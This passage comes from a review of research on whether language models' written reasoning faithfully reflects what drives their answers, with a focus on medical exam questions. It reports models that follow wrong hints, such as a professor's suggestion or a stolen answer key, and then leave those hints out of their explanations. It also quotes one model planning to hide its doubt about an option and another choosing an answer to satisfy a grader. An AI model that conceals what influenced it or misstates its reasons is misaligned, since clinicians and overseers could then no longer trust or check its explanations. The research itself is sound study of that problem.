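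An answer that mentions the hint can still be unsafe. In another case, DeepSeek-R1 openly wrote that the professor's emphasis on option D overrode an inconsistency it had noticed. The model followed the professor's wrong suggestion on 328 of the 498 questions. Disclosure does let a reader who knows the professor was wrong discount the answer.

### What the 55.4% figure counts

The one-letter answers are the biggest problem with the headline figure, because they leave no room to mention the hint. According to the appendix of Young's *Lie to Me*, which used the same dataset, all twelve models were told to think step by step and then give the final answer "as a single letter", so a model that replied "C" was following instructions. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-27B often added an unrequested explanation, where they could mention the hint. The differences between models therefore partly reflect how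 literally each one followed the instruction. Young doesn't report how many answers were bare letters, so the rate can't be recalculated without them.

The count for the thinking text has the opposite weakness, because a keyword can appear there even when the model doesn't acknowledge the influence. Reasoning models often begin by restating the user's message. In one published example, GPT-OSS-120B copied the sentence about unauthorised access and then concluded that it should answer B. The copied sentence clearly mattered in this case, but the program would have counted it even if the model had never referred to it again.

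Some of the keywords are also ordinary clinical words. "Source" signals the metadata hint, "evaluation" the grading hint, "pattern" the reordered options, and "consistent" the model's earlier answer. A medical text can easily mention the source of an infection, a restrictive pattern on a lung function test, or findings consistent with pneumonia. Thinking text is usually much longer than the answer, so it is more likely to contain such a word by chance.

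The reordered options provide a rough check on accidental matches, because that hint adds no text for the model to mention. The program still found "pattern" or "sequence" in at least one of the two texts in about 62% of those cases, and nearly all of these matches must be accidental. There were only 186 such cases, so leaving them out barely changes the overall rate. Accidental matches can't explain the whole result, however, because the thinking-only rate was 62.7% for the stolen answer key, and its keywords ("unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential") seldom appear by chance in an answer to an exam question.

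The program could also miss acknowledgements in the answer. Step-3.5-Flash's answer referred to "the provided answer key", but the program would count this as an omission because the phrase contains none of those four words. Qwen3.5-27B wrote in one answer that it had to choose D to satisfy an automated grading system. Young presents this as an example of openness, but the passage he quotes contains none of the three keywords he lists for that hint.

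The arithmetic has two smaller problems. About 6.5% of the responses reached a length limit and may have lost text that mentioned the hint. Young estimates that this adds at most about three percentage points to the overall rate. He gives thinking-only rates of 65.6% for the responses that reached the limit and 47.4% for the rest, but these combine to about 48.6%, not the overall 55.4%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The counts for GPT-OSS-120B with grading hints also disagree. According to the text, the model gave a bare letter in 447 of 452 cases, but the table lists 393 thinking-only cases out of 422. Both versions put the rate above 90%, so the conclusion about that model doesn't change.

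The thinking mentions hints far more often than the answer does, so the direction of the result is secure. The figure of 55.4% is much less secure, because it applies to models that had been told to answer with a letter and depends on a short list of keywords. It does not estimate how often a model hides something from a patient who has asked for an explanation.

### When the judges disagree

A human reader or a language model can judge more intelligently than a keyword search, but the result then depends on what the judge counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to 10,276 cases from the same experiment, leaving out the reordered options. Because all three were applied only to the reasoning, the results can't replace the 55.4% figure, but they show how much such figures depend on the method.

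The first method searched for 38 word patterns, such as "professor" followed by "suggests", and found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of cases. A panel of three language models then judged every case without a match, which raised the rate to Young's overall figure of 82.6%. For his rate of 69.7%, Claude Sonnet 4 judged all the cases from scratch under a stricter standard, which required the reasoning to show that the hint was a reason for the answer.

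For Qwen3.5-27B, the panel method gave 98.9% and Claude gave 68.3%. The model ranked first of twelve by one method and seventh by the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The difference between the methods also varied widely by hint, as the table shows. The table's first column of figures comes from the keyword count, and the other two show how often each method found an acknowledgement in the reasoning.

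| Hint | Keyword in thinking only | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own earlier answer | 72.2% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Stolen answer key | 62.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading system | 56.2% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Metadata | 55.4% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Professor | 38.7% | 97.3% | 53.9% |

The professor hint produced the largest disagreement. In 883 cases the panel method found an acknowledgement and Claude did not, while the reverse happened only twice. In a typical case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, then that its own careful analysis also leads to B. The pattern search counts this reasoning as faithful because it detects the mention of the professor, while Claude counts it as unfaithful because the model claims to have analysed the question independently.

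Young regards both readings as defensible. But in all these cases the model gave a different answer without the hint, which makes its claim of independent analysis doubtful and favours the stricter reading. In a medical equivalent, a model would diagnose a muscle strain without the consultant's opinion, but when given that opinion would write "the consultant suspects a clot, and having reviewed the findings independently I agree". The answer mentions the consultant, but the doctor would wrongly count it as a second opinion.

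Young had no human labels to check the three methods against, and the judges did not always see the full text. The panel saw 4,000 characters of each thinking text and Claude saw up to 8,000, taken from the beginning and the end. Keywords appeared in 87.8% of thinking texts, but Claude, applying a stricter standard, accepted only 69.7% of a nearly identical set of cases. This suggests that the keyword count overstates how often the thinking acknowledges an influence. Having the same judge read the thinking and the answer separately would measure their divergence better. Young planned to do this, at an estimated cost of $98.

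When a question has four options, a model that changes its answer for a reason unrelated to the hint has about a one in three chance of landing on the hinted option. *CRoS* (2026) describes a tighter test that uses open-ended questions the model has already answered correctly without a hint. The model is unlikely to reach a specific wrong answer by chance, so if it gives the hinted one, the hint is very probably the cause.

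### Concealment or ordinary editing

A model can leave a hint out of its answer to conceal it, or because it leaves out most of its deliberation, just as a doctor's letter to a patient doesn't list every diagnosis she considered. Young allows for both explanations and says that the counts alone are not enough to tell them apart.

There is good evidence that visible answers leave out deliberation of all kinds. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) classified the steps in models' thinking and in their final explanations with a scheme teachers use to sort mental tasks, from simple recall up to evaluation. Evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in the thinking but only 5.4% of those in the output, where nearly three quarters were recall and the application of known methods. The study describes this as expected compression, since an explanation is meant to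 be a concise solution. If a model weighs a hint in the evaluative part of its thinking, the answer may leave out the hint along with the rest of that part.

Young's best evidence for concealment is a remark in GPT-OSS-120B's thinking, where the model planned not to "explicitly state 'D is false'" in its final reasoning, in order "to avoid confusion". The model had concluded that the option it was about to give was false and planned not to tell the reader, which is a serious omission whatever the motive. However, it planned to leave out its doubt about the option rather than the hint, and its stated purpose was clarity. Young reports such remarks in a subset of the cases he read but gives no count, so they can't show how common the behaviour is.

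The rates at which answers leave out different hints give little evidence about whether models hide embarrassing influences. If they did, answers should leave out the stolen answer key more often than innocent hints. They do leave it out more often than the professor (62.7% compared with 38.7%), but they most often leave out the model's own earlier answer, which is hardly embarrassing. The keyword lists also differ from hint to hint, and it is much easier to mention an answer key without the word "unauthorized" than to mention a professor without the word "professor".

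Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models MMLU questions with misleading hints and prompted them to reason step by step. Without further instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. When he then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced their reasoning, they answered that they had noticed a hint in 99.4% of the trials. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and deliberately left them out.

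This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Mehta concedes that asking about hints may prompt a model to say it noticed one, and the model can still find the hint in the conversation when asked. Another of his experiments shows that models can be suggestible, since they reported a hint in 68.2% of trials when he told them to look for hints in questions that contained none.

Most of the unmentioned hints also had no visible effect on the answer. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product and ignored a tag that marked another option as verified. When asked later, it said it had seen the tag and thought it was wrong. It is normal to leave a rejected suggestion out of an answer. Across all 5,788 trials in the main experiment, models chose the hinted option 1,281 times and mentioned the hint in 899 of those cases, or 70%. This overstates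 how often models mention hints without being told to, because Mehta had told them to report hints in a third of the trials, but the rate is still much higher than the 20.7% figure suggests.

Mehta also tested two remedies. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate at which they mentioned the hint by only 1.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Telling them to look for hints and report them made them acknowledge hints much more often. But in a separate comparison, this instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the models followed the misleading hint in 53.2% of trials instead of 29.5%. The questions differed between conditions, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, adding "list anything that may have biased you" to a medical prompt may make the answer less accurate.

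*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a limit on what can be inferred from a hint test. The test shows that the model gave a different answer when the hint was present and did not mention the hint. The claim that the model settled on its answer first and then wrote reasoning to fit it is an inference. Claiming that the model concealed the hint requires a further inference about why it left the hint out, and existing experiments give little direct evidence about that beyond a few remarks in the thinking.

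### Incomplete or unfaithful

A more basic objection is that leaving out a hint, for whatever reason, may not make an explanation unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any explanation in sentences has to leave out most of a model's computation, but an incomplete explanation is still accurate if everything it states contributed to the answer. Researchers who fail an explanation for omitting the professor have decided in advance which factor it should mention. Their test would also pass an explanation that named the professor and got everything else wrong.

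Zaman and Srivastava support this argument with experiments on three small models, and later on two larger ones. By the usual hint test, at least 80% of the small models' influenced answers came with unfaithful reasoning. They then replaced all the reasoning that had failed the test with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it, even though it never mentioned the hint. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model and 72% for one of the larger ones.

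They also measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning, with a method called causal mediation analysis. It compares two effects on the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = probability with the hint and the original reasoning − probability with neither the hint nor the new reasoning

indirect effect = probability without the hint but with the new reasoning − probability with neither the hint nor the new reasoning

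The "original reasoning" is what the model writes when the hint is absent, and the "new reasoning" is what it writes when the hint is present. Suppose the hint is a consultant's opinion, and the model gives a clot a probability of 10% from the case and its original reasoning alone. Adding the opinion while keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 points. Leaving the opinion out but replacing the original reasoning with the new reasoning raises the probability from 10% to 35%, so the indirect effect is 25 points. The opinion affects the answer through the new reasoning, even though the new reasoning never mentions the consultant.

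With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. With the metadata hint, which states the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger. These results are good evidence that such reasoning sometimes affects the answer.

They are weaker evidence that the reasoning is a good explanation. A one-sided argument for a clot will push a model towards answering "clot" even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model came to favour that diagnosis. The doctor would see the argument that led to the final answer, but she wouldn't learn that the consultant's opinion had biased it.

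In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava sampled up to 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. For one small model with the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% at 16 responses. They take this rise as a sign that the omissions are mostly due to compression. But the chance rises with *k* whenever a model mentions the hint at all. If 2 responses out of 16 mention it, the chance of finding at least one mention among 8 of them is 77%, but the chance for a single response, which is all a patient normally reads, is only 12.5%. The more informative finding is that the small models' chance of mentioning the metadata hint or a pattern of marked options barely rose with *k*, which means that they almost never mentioned either.

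Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Most of the mentions it reported were therefore false, and it missed most of the real ones. They repeated two of the tests using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held. They don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

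Their title is a reply to an earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), who respond briefly in the November 2026 version. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. They also define faithfulness differently, requiring a faithful explanation to be complete. It must disclose all the critical causes of the conclusion, though it need not describe every internal computation. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) takes a similar position and treats incompleteness as one type of unfaithfulness.

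Much of the dispute is therefore about the meaning of a word, and the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues describe reasoning that leaves out a mental shortcut as "lossy, not false" and potentially useful once someone has validated it. An answer that gives sound reasons but omits a minor influence fits this description. They call reasoning "actively misleading" only when it presents a decision process other than the real one, as DeepSeek-R1's answer about catheters appears to do with its invented mechanism.

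On the main point of disagreement, Barez and colleagues have the better case in medicine. An explanation can't list everything, but a hint test counts only cases in which adding the hint changed the answer. A doctor needs to know about an influence that can change the diagnosis, whether she calls the explanation unfaithful or merely incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the rest of the explanation may still be accurate and worth reading. A high rate of acknowledgement is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems because, as Barez and colleagues note, a model that reports every hint may still leave out other causes or include steps that had no effect on the answer.

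Human doctors also rationalise, but Barez and colleagues argue that in critical fields people can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas many systems present a model's reasoning without any such check. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from April 2024 to June 2025, and checked the results for medicine and other high-stakes fields by hand. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation, for example because they used it to diagnose the model's errors. A researcher who looks for the cause of a wrong diagnosis in the written reasoning won't find it if the model left it out.

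## Testing whether the stated medical reasons affect the answer

An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by giving reasons that made no difference to the answer, like the urate crystals in the gout example. Several groups have run the same kind of deletion test on medical questions, but their results conflict, largely because they deleted different things.

### Redacting the findings a model cites

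In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Halimat Afolabi and colleagues ran the test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial models released in 2025. They drew 100 questions at random from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. They asked each model for an answer letter and up to five reasoning steps, each with a phrase copied word for word from the question. For each phrase, they then asked the model the question again with only that phrase replaced by the word "REDACTED". They counted a step as causal if redacting its phrase changed the answer.

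One question describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair. Some of his white blood cells contain large bubbles filled with microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The model cited the infections, the colouring and the blood cells, so the researchers asked the question three more times, each time redacting the phrase that described one of these findings.

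They report four measures:

causal density = share of a question's cited steps whose removal changes the answer, averaged over all questions

damage rate = share of removals that make a right answer wrong, averaged over the questions first answered correctly

rescue rate = share of removals that make a wrong answer right, averaged over the questions first answered wrongly

net flip = damage rate − rescue rate

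Suppose the woman with the swollen calf appears in an exam question, and the model correctly diagnoses a clot in the lung. It cites five findings: the flight, the swollen calf, the breathlessness, a fast pulse and a low oxygen level. Only redacting the calf changes the answer, which becomes pneumonia. The causal density and the damage rate for this question are therefore both 1 ÷ 5 = 20%. The rescue rate applies only to questions that the model got wrong. In a second invented case, the model mistakes gout for a joint infection and again cites five findings. It switches to gout if the researcher redacts either the fever or the raised white cell count, so the rescue rate is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. Over the two questions, the causal density is 30% and the net flip is 20 − 40 = −20 percentage points.

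The table gives the real results. The net flips are the published figures, which differ by up to three points from the result of subtracting the rounded rates.

| Model | Accuracy, full question | Accuracy, one phrase redacted | Causal density | Damage rate | Rescue rate | Net flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 10% | 5% | 31% | −28 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 78% | 12% | 11% | 14% | −4 |
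| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 84% | 11% | 9% | 22% | −16 |

Removing a cited step changed the answer about one time in ten. Afolabi and colleagues also read the negative net flips as a sign that the explanations were often unfaithful, because removing a step seemed to help more often than it hurt. They report in the main text that Claude lost only one point of accuracy, but the damage and rescue rates imply about 78% accuracy after redaction, which agrees with the table.

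### What an unchanged answer can mean

An unchanged answer after a stated reason is redacted is weak evidence that the reason didn't matter, because the same information may remain elsewhere in the text. In the boy's case, redacting "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves the next sentence, which mentions that he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections.

A clue that appears only once can be redundant too. The silver hair and the abnormal blood cells point to the same syndrome, so a model that uses both might still reach the right answer if one were removed. Jiang and colleagues object in their review that redacting one step at a time can't distinguish a step the model didn't need from one that overlaps with the remaining steps. Afolabi and colleagues call their own figure a lower bound on causal influence because it misses interactions between steps, and they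 propose removing several at once.

The experiment also changes the question rather than the reasoning, so the model writes new reasoning after each redaction. If the answer changes, it depended on the redacted finding, but the sentence that cited the finding may still have had no effect on the answer. The reasoning steps were also part of the visible answer, and the study did not examine any thinking text that came before it.

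The figure could be too high because some of the answers might have changed by chance, even if the question had not been altered. The models ran on their default settings, and the experiment had no control in which a model answered the same unaltered question twice.

The rescue rates are the least reliable results. ChatGPT's 31% is an average over only the 8 questions it initially got wrong. Gemini initially got 11 wrong and Claude 14. The 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's net flip runs from −54 to −2 points, and the intervals for the other two models include zero.

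The net flip also compares rates for two groups of very different sizes, the questions a model originally got right and those it got wrong. If the researchers redacted one cited phrase at random from each of the 100 questions, ChatGPT would on average lose 92 × 0.05 = 4.6 right answers and gain 8 × 0.31 = 2.5. Claude would lose 9.5 and gain 2.0, and Gemini would lose 8.0 and gain 2.4. Redacting a phrase therefore hurt more often than it helped for all three models, despite the negative net flips.

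A rescue doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful. In the invented gout case, the model gave the fever as a reason for diagnosing an infection, and it stopped diagnosing an infection once the fever was removed. So its explanation correctly included the finding that misled it. By the study's own definition, every step whose removal rescues an answer is causal.

Afolabi and colleagues reply to a different objection, that the word "REDACTED" may itself disturb the model because such text is unusual in a medical question. They cite *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) as evidence that redaction doesn't meaningfully affect performance. But that work used older models, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, on tasks such as judging a text's sentiment, and it found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation.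 Afolabi and colleagues accept that they can't rule out an effect of the masking, and they call a negative net flip likely evidence of unfaithfulness but not definitive proof. They recommend a control with neutral placeholder text, but neither this nor the cited work addresses the problem of redundant clues.

### Editing the reasoning itself

Other researchers have edited the reasoning instead of the question. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from models' written reasoning on six tasks, including MedQA. On the medical questions, fewer than 2% of removals changed the answer of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. The figure was 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% for xAI's Grok-4 in its reasoning mode, both from 2025. A figure of 10% for one group of models therefore can't be generalized to all medical models.

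Redundancy affects this test too, and another of their experiments suggests how much. It used artificial tasks that controlled whether the clues agreed. When a single clue settled the question, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time. When the clues conflicted, as in a review that praises a film's story and condemns its acting, the figure rose to 35%. The same model's answers can thus appear independent of its reasoning when the evidence is consistent and dependent on it when the evidence is mixed. Exam questions often contain several clues to one diagnosis, but a patient with heart failure and a chest infection has symptoms that suggest different diagnoses, so a result from exam questions may not hold for that patient.

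In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models using four sets of medical questions, editing both the question and the reasoning. Eleven were small open-weight models released between 2023 and early 2025. The others were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025.

In one test, each model continued from damaged reasoning, for example with half the steps missing or two steps swapped. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy moved by no more than 1.6 percentage points. The reasoning may still have affected the answers, because changes in both directions can cancel out in the average. Cutting Mistral-7B's reasoning short changed 30% of its answers, even though its overall accuracy rose slightly when its reasoning was damaged. The models also still had the question, so they could work out the answer again.

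In another test, the researchers changed details in the questions and checked whether the models' new reasoning reflected the changes. They made 10,615 changes to a patient's age or sex, the severity of a condition, or whether a symptom was present. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and chose the same drug. The table shows the results for the 11 open-weight models.

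| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the change | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention the change | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The 72.9% needs careful interpretation because keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found none where they both agreed that the edit had clearly made the original answer wrong. A model that doesn't mention a patient's new age may have overlooked it, or the age may be irrelevant to the question. The 16.6% is more troubling because in those cases the edit changed the answer without any sign of it in the reasoning.

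Xu and colleagues also deleted whole sentences from the questions, much as Afolabi and colleagues did. This changed between 33% and 72% of answers, depending on the model, but adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a cousin's trip abroad, changed between 17% and 72%. Much of the effect therefore came from instability in small models rather than reliance on the deleted fact. Without a similar comparison, we can't tell how much of Afolabi and colleagues' 10% also came from instability.

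Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't cause the model's choice of answer letter. They treat this as a weaker criticism than unfaithfulness, which would also require the reasoning to misdescribe what did cause the choice. They don't claim to have shown unfaithfulness. Decorative reasoning can still help a doctor check an answer.

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, found much stronger effects in two small models that answer questions about medical images, LLaVA-Med (2024) and MedGemma (2025). They changed one clinical detail in the model's reasoning, such as whether an abnormality was present, so that the edited text implied a different answer. They then put the edited text in place of the original reasoning and had the model answer immediately. LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma in 61.6%. Rewording the reasoning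 without changing any clinical fact changed at most 3.3% of answers, so the new detail caused nearly all of the effect.

These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues. The reasoning in the image study averaged 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, and one altered detail could determine the answer to a yes-or-no question. The models also could not work through the problem again. Longer reasoning with several supporting facts gives a model more ways to recover from one damaged step.

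The same edit had less effect on LLaVA-Med when the researchers presented it differently. The model adopted the implied answer in 33.3% of cases when the text was labeled "Evidence" and came with an instruction to trust it, and in 16.0% when it was labeled "Your own earlier finding" and had no such instruction. A low score on one version of the test therefore doesn't show that a model ignores its reasoning. Both models were especially poor at following edits that swapped left and right. Even when the edited text appeared in place of their own reasoning, LLaVA-Med adopted only 17.2% of these changes and MedGemma 47.4%. A radiologist who read "left lung" in the reasoning would therefore have little reason to be confident that the answer was about the left lung.

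### Following a wrong hint

Afolabi and colleagues also ran a hint test on their 100 questions. They added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning and an answer letter. When the hint was right, accuracy rose to 99% or 100%. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
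|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint. It never mentioned a correct hint, which suggests that it tended to mention hints when they conflicted with the case. These figures cover only the visible explanation, and models often mention hints in their thinking text but leave them out of the answer.

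The researchers detected mentions with a program that searched for phrases containing the word "hint", excluding some, such as "despite the hint". The program would not have counted an explanation that said "the question gives B as correct" as a mention. Its results matched human readers' judgments in spot checks, but the researchers describe its figures as lower bounds.

Following the hint may simply have been cooperation. The hint came from the same person as the question, with no source and no reason to doubt it, and people who set exam questions usually know the answers. A junior doctor whose consultant says that the biopsy showed lymphoma would be right to accept it. Afolabi and colleagues concede that it is unsurprising for models trained to follow instructions to obey an explicit hint, but they argue that safe clinical reasoning requires a model to appraise everything it receives.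 Young warns that more explicit wording may lead models to follow hints more often and also to mention them more often.

Bhowal and colleagues measured part of this obedience by deleting an instruction to trust the text from their labelled-evidence prompt. Without the instruction, MedGemma changed its answer in 46.9% of cases instead of 55.9%, so about a sixth of its apparent use of the evidence was compliance with the instruction. The deletion made no significant difference to LLaVA-Med. The stated source of the text mattered little. MedGemma changed its answer in 46.1% of cases when the text was attributed to "a senior radiologist" and 42.5% when it was attributed to "a medical student", and LLaVA-Med showed no significant difference between the two.

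ChatGPT and Gemini left the hint out of their reasons for choosing B, and cooperation doesn't excuse that omission even if it could excuse the choice. The hint test is better evidence of unfaithful explanations than the redaction test, because comparison with the unhinted answers shows that the hint was usually why they chose B. The test doesn't show how these models would treat a less direct influence, such as a doubtful diagnosis in a referral letter.

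To test whether answer position influenced the models, the researchers gave each one three worked examples whose correct answer was always B, then a new question. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but an explanation doesn't need to mention an influence that the model ignored. Turpin and colleagues had found strong effects of this kind in older models. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more robust or that MedQA's questions may be easier. Gemini, however, scored 80% when the right answer was B and 97% when it was another letter, which is the reverse of the expected bias.

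### Seven kinds of medical hint

A larger hint test gives some idea of which influences matter. For Ji, Guo and colleagues, in *MedOmni-45°*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, the material was 1,804 medical multiple-choice questions. Each appeared once without a hint and 14 times with one, because the researchers wrote seven kinds of hint and aimed each at two different options. The hints were:

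- an appeal to a clinical guideline
- a suggestion from the user
- visual highlighting of an option
- information from a doubtful source
- an answer embedded in structured data
- a preference built into the scoring instructions
- a reference to the model's own earlier answer

The researchers tested seven models, three from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1) and four from 2025 (QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B, o4-mini-high and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1).

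The researchers measure resistance to hints, or "anti-sycophancy", as one minus the share of hinted questions on which a model switches to the hinted option. They measure faithfulness as the share of those switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The printed formula for faithfulness instead divides by all the hinted questions, but QwQ-32B could not have scored as high as 84% under that formula while resisting hints better than average. The researchers combine the two measures into a safety score and plot it against accuracy without hints. A model on the 45° line would have equal safety and accuracy scores.

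No model got above the line. QwQ-32B came closest, at 43.81°. Across the models, safety and accuracy had a correlation of −0.53, which Ji and colleagues describe as a trade-off. But with only seven models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in five. Accuracy also varied little, from 78.2% to 82.8%.

GPT-4o was the most accurate model, and it and o4-mini-high resisted hints about 10 points better than the open-weight models, so the trade-off isn't clearly between accuracy and resistance to hints. GPT-4o's safety score was lower because it acknowledged only 20% to 30% of the hints it followed. Doctors might therefore choose different models depending on whether they care more about resistance to hints or acknowledgment of them, and a single safety score doesn't show how a model does on each.

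The acknowledgement rate also depended on the kind of hint. It averaged below 10% when the hint was an answer embedded in structured data or a reference to the model's own earlier answer, although references to the earlier answer rarely changed the model's choice. Appeals to guidelines had little effect on either the acknowledgement rate or the choice. Models resisted hints 8 to 12 points better on the 500 questions from MedMCQA, a public set that mostly tests recall, than on the questions that required more reasoning. This suggests that hints would do more harm in difficult cases than in textbook ones.

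### Replacing the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reason through a question or recognise its answer. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. For example, a model that had worked out that a patient needed only reassurance should have chosen the new option when reassurance was no longer listed.

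In March and April 2025, Bedi and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, prompting all of them to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 lost the least accuracy, falling from 93% to 84%, and o3-mini fell from 96% to 79%. Llama-3.3-70B lost the most, falling from 81% to 43%. Bedi and colleagues conclude that high benchmark scores depend partly on familiar answer patterns.

Accuracy fell sharply, but the experiment doesn't test whether the models' explanations were faithful, because the researchers didn't compare the models' stated reasons with their answers. A model might also reason correctly and still pick the best remaining treatment, because choosing "none of the other answers" requires confidently rejecting every other option. The two models trained specifically for reasoning did best, so written reasoning may have helped. The sample is small, and all six models are now more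 than a year and a half old.

Newer models have a related weakness. *From Small to Large* (November 2026) tested 12 current models on four medical benchmarks. With the answer options shown, the best models scored at or above expert level, while most of the smaller ones scored 8 to 21 percentage points below it. Without the options, the models did much worse, and the smaller ones lost the most. The paper concludes that the benchmarks are a bigger limitation than the models, and it recommends giving the reasoning the same weight as the final choice when reporting results.

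### Ratings by physicians and lay people

In their last experiment, Afolabi and colleagues took 30 posts from r/AskDocs, an online forum where people seek medical advice, and asked each of their three models for one concise reply to each post. Five physicians and ten lay people then rated all 90 replies on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written which reply.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
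|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
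| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

The physicians saw clear differences among the three models in accuracy and completeness, while the lay people trusted all three about equally. ChatGPT's replies tended to be harder for lay people to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. For Gemini, lay people placed more trust in the replies that physicians rated as more accurate. The study calculated 45 such correlations from 30 posts per model. Eight were significant, and about two would be expected by chance. The lay raters had an average age of about 25, and most of the physicians were still in training. Claude's replies were also limited to 300 tokens each, which may have made them less complete.

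The physicians saw only the finished replies, so they could judge whether the reasons were sound and consistent. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility, although the paper describes them as assessments of faithfulness. The three models received nearly identical scores for logical consistency, even though Claude mentioned wrong hints in about half of its explanations and the other two models never did. A reply whose diagnosis came from a hint could still have received the highest scores if it gave well-chosen medical reasons.

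## Clinical cases in which the reasoning and the conclusion disagree

A model can give the wrong diagnosis after writing the right one a few lines earlier in its reasoning. Researchers can find such cases by comparing the diagnosis in the reasoning with the one in the answer, without adding hints to the prompt or deleting parts of the reasoning. Deciding which diagnosis the reasoning reached is much harder.

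### Correct diagnoses missing from the answer

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 40 rare cases from published reports. GPT-4o-mini is a small general-purpose model from 2024, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B is a small open-weight model trained for medical reasoning. Clinicians prepared five versions of each case, so each model diagnosed 200 case versions. The first version was the full narrative, including the name of the disease. The second left out only the name, and the other three also left out progressively more of the clues.

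The prompt told both models to write a section headed "Thinking" and then a "Final Response". Whenever the final diagnosis was wrong, a program searched the Thinking section for the correct one. The result is the reasoning-to-output mismatch:

mismatch rate = wrong answers whose reasoning contains the correct diagnosis ÷ all wrong answers

The rate was 68.6% of 86 wrong answers for GPT-4o-mini and 44.0% of 100 for HuatuoGPT. The table gives the rates for each version of the cases, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

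| Version of the case | GPT-4o-mini: wrong answers | Correct diagnosis in reasoning | HuatuoGPT: wrong answers | Correct diagnosis in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full narrative | 2 | 2 (100%) | 9 | 7 (77.8%) |
| Name of disease removed | 14 | 12 (85.7%) | 16 | 7 (43.8%) |
| Strongest clue also removed | 15 | 8 (53.3%) | 21 | 9 (42.9%) |
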